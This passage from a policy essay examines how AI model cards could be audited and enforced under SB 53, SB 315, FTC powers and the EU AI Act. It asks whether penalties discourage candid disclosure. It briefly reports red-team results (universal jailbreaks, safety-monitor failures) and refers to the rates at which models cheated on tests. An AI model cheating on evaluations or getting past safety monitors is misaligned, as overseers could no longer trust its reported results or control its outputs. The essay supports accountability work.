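Most of this scrutiny still depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations in the White House accord of September 2026, according to UA.News, but the accord is voluntary. A company that broke it would mainly suffer embarrassment, unless it had also told the public that it was complying.

Illinois will go further with SB 315, which starts annual audits in 2028. A yearly audit is too slow to check each card before customers rely on it. Anthropic alone published five cards between late July and early November 2026, for Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. An auditor could more usefully examine how a company produces its cards, for example whether it keeps transcripts and whether its safeguards run for every user. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people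 find a suitable firm, but registration doesn't show that the firm has checked any particular claim.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI developers could matter for claims that SB 53 doesn't cover. The commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and it has long treated breaking a public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as deception. It could therefore examine an inflated coding score or a misleading statement about prompt injection, even if the error had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It can also demand internal documents. For a first deception it usually obtains an order to stop, with fines if the company violates it, so the immediate penalty may be small.

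The European Commission has the widest powers over the model itself. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California's remedy under SB 53 is a civil penalty. If a court found that a developer had misdescribed a dangerous model in its card, the developer could pay the penalty and keep selling the model, although a sensible company would probably correct the card.

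### Whether liability makes cards less candid

Penalties for false statements give a developer a reason to write less. Suppose a detailed card contains 400 checkable statements about serious risks, a short one contains 40, and each statement has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The detailed card has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 18% for the short one. A cautious lawyer might therefore cut most of the detail, and readers would lose hundreds of correct statements along with about two wrong ones.

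SB 53's good-faith exception answers much of this objection. An honest and reasonable mistake isn't a violation, so a developer that tested carefully is unlikely to be penalised for a faulty scorer or a mislabelled budget. The maximum penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and having to disclose internal documents in a lawsuit.

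One limit of the exception is that it protects statements but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the company could say it had honestly believed it was complying. That would help against a charge of making a false statement, but OpenAI would still have left out safeguards that its framework required.

Liability could also discourage caution. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the High category without definitive evidence, and the allegation against the company depends on that choice. Another company might decide it is safer to call a borderline model "below High" and avoid the extra duties. The exception would protect that statement only if it was reasonable, so the attorney general would need to know about the warning tests the model had passed. A developer that expects such an investigation might prefer that its staff not write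 down their doubts, which would hurt safety more than a shorter card would.

The cards published since SB 53 took effect don't show an obvious retreat from disclosure. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reported that its red-teamers had found six complete universal jailbreaks and 132 cases in which a safety monitor failed to block harmful content. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had built a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. Anthropic later voluntarily disclosed the gap in its biological weapons classifiers. It also warned about its research threshold in its share-offering documents, which carry a greater risk of lawsuits, before it did so in its system cards.

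This evidence is limited because developers may be candid only while they believe enforcement is unlikely. The first large penalty could change their behaviour, especially if it were for something the company had disclosed itself. Prosecutors could reduce that danger by treating prompt self-correction as a strong reason for leniency, and saying so publicly. Brundage and colleagues recommend a related safe harbour from legal action for outside auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

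A rule on what cards must contain would address the incentive more directly. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 2% chance that the published rate at which a model cheated will turn out to be wrong and lead to a $1 million penalty. Publishing the rate has an expected cost of $20,000, and omitting it costs nothing. If the law required the rate and omitting it had a 50% chance of bringing the same penalty, the expected cost of omission would be $500,000. The developer would then have a financial reason to publish, and the good-faith exception would still protect it if it made an honest error.

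If a law sets minimum contents for cards, developers may disclose nothing more, and a rule that names particular tests will go out of date as quickly as SWE-bench Verified did. A legislature could keep the rule from going out of date by requiring facts about whichever tests a developer relies on, such as the checkpoint, safeguards, tools, budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to publish the TerminalBench result behind its judgement on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and the Midas Project could then have argued about the evidence as well as the wording.
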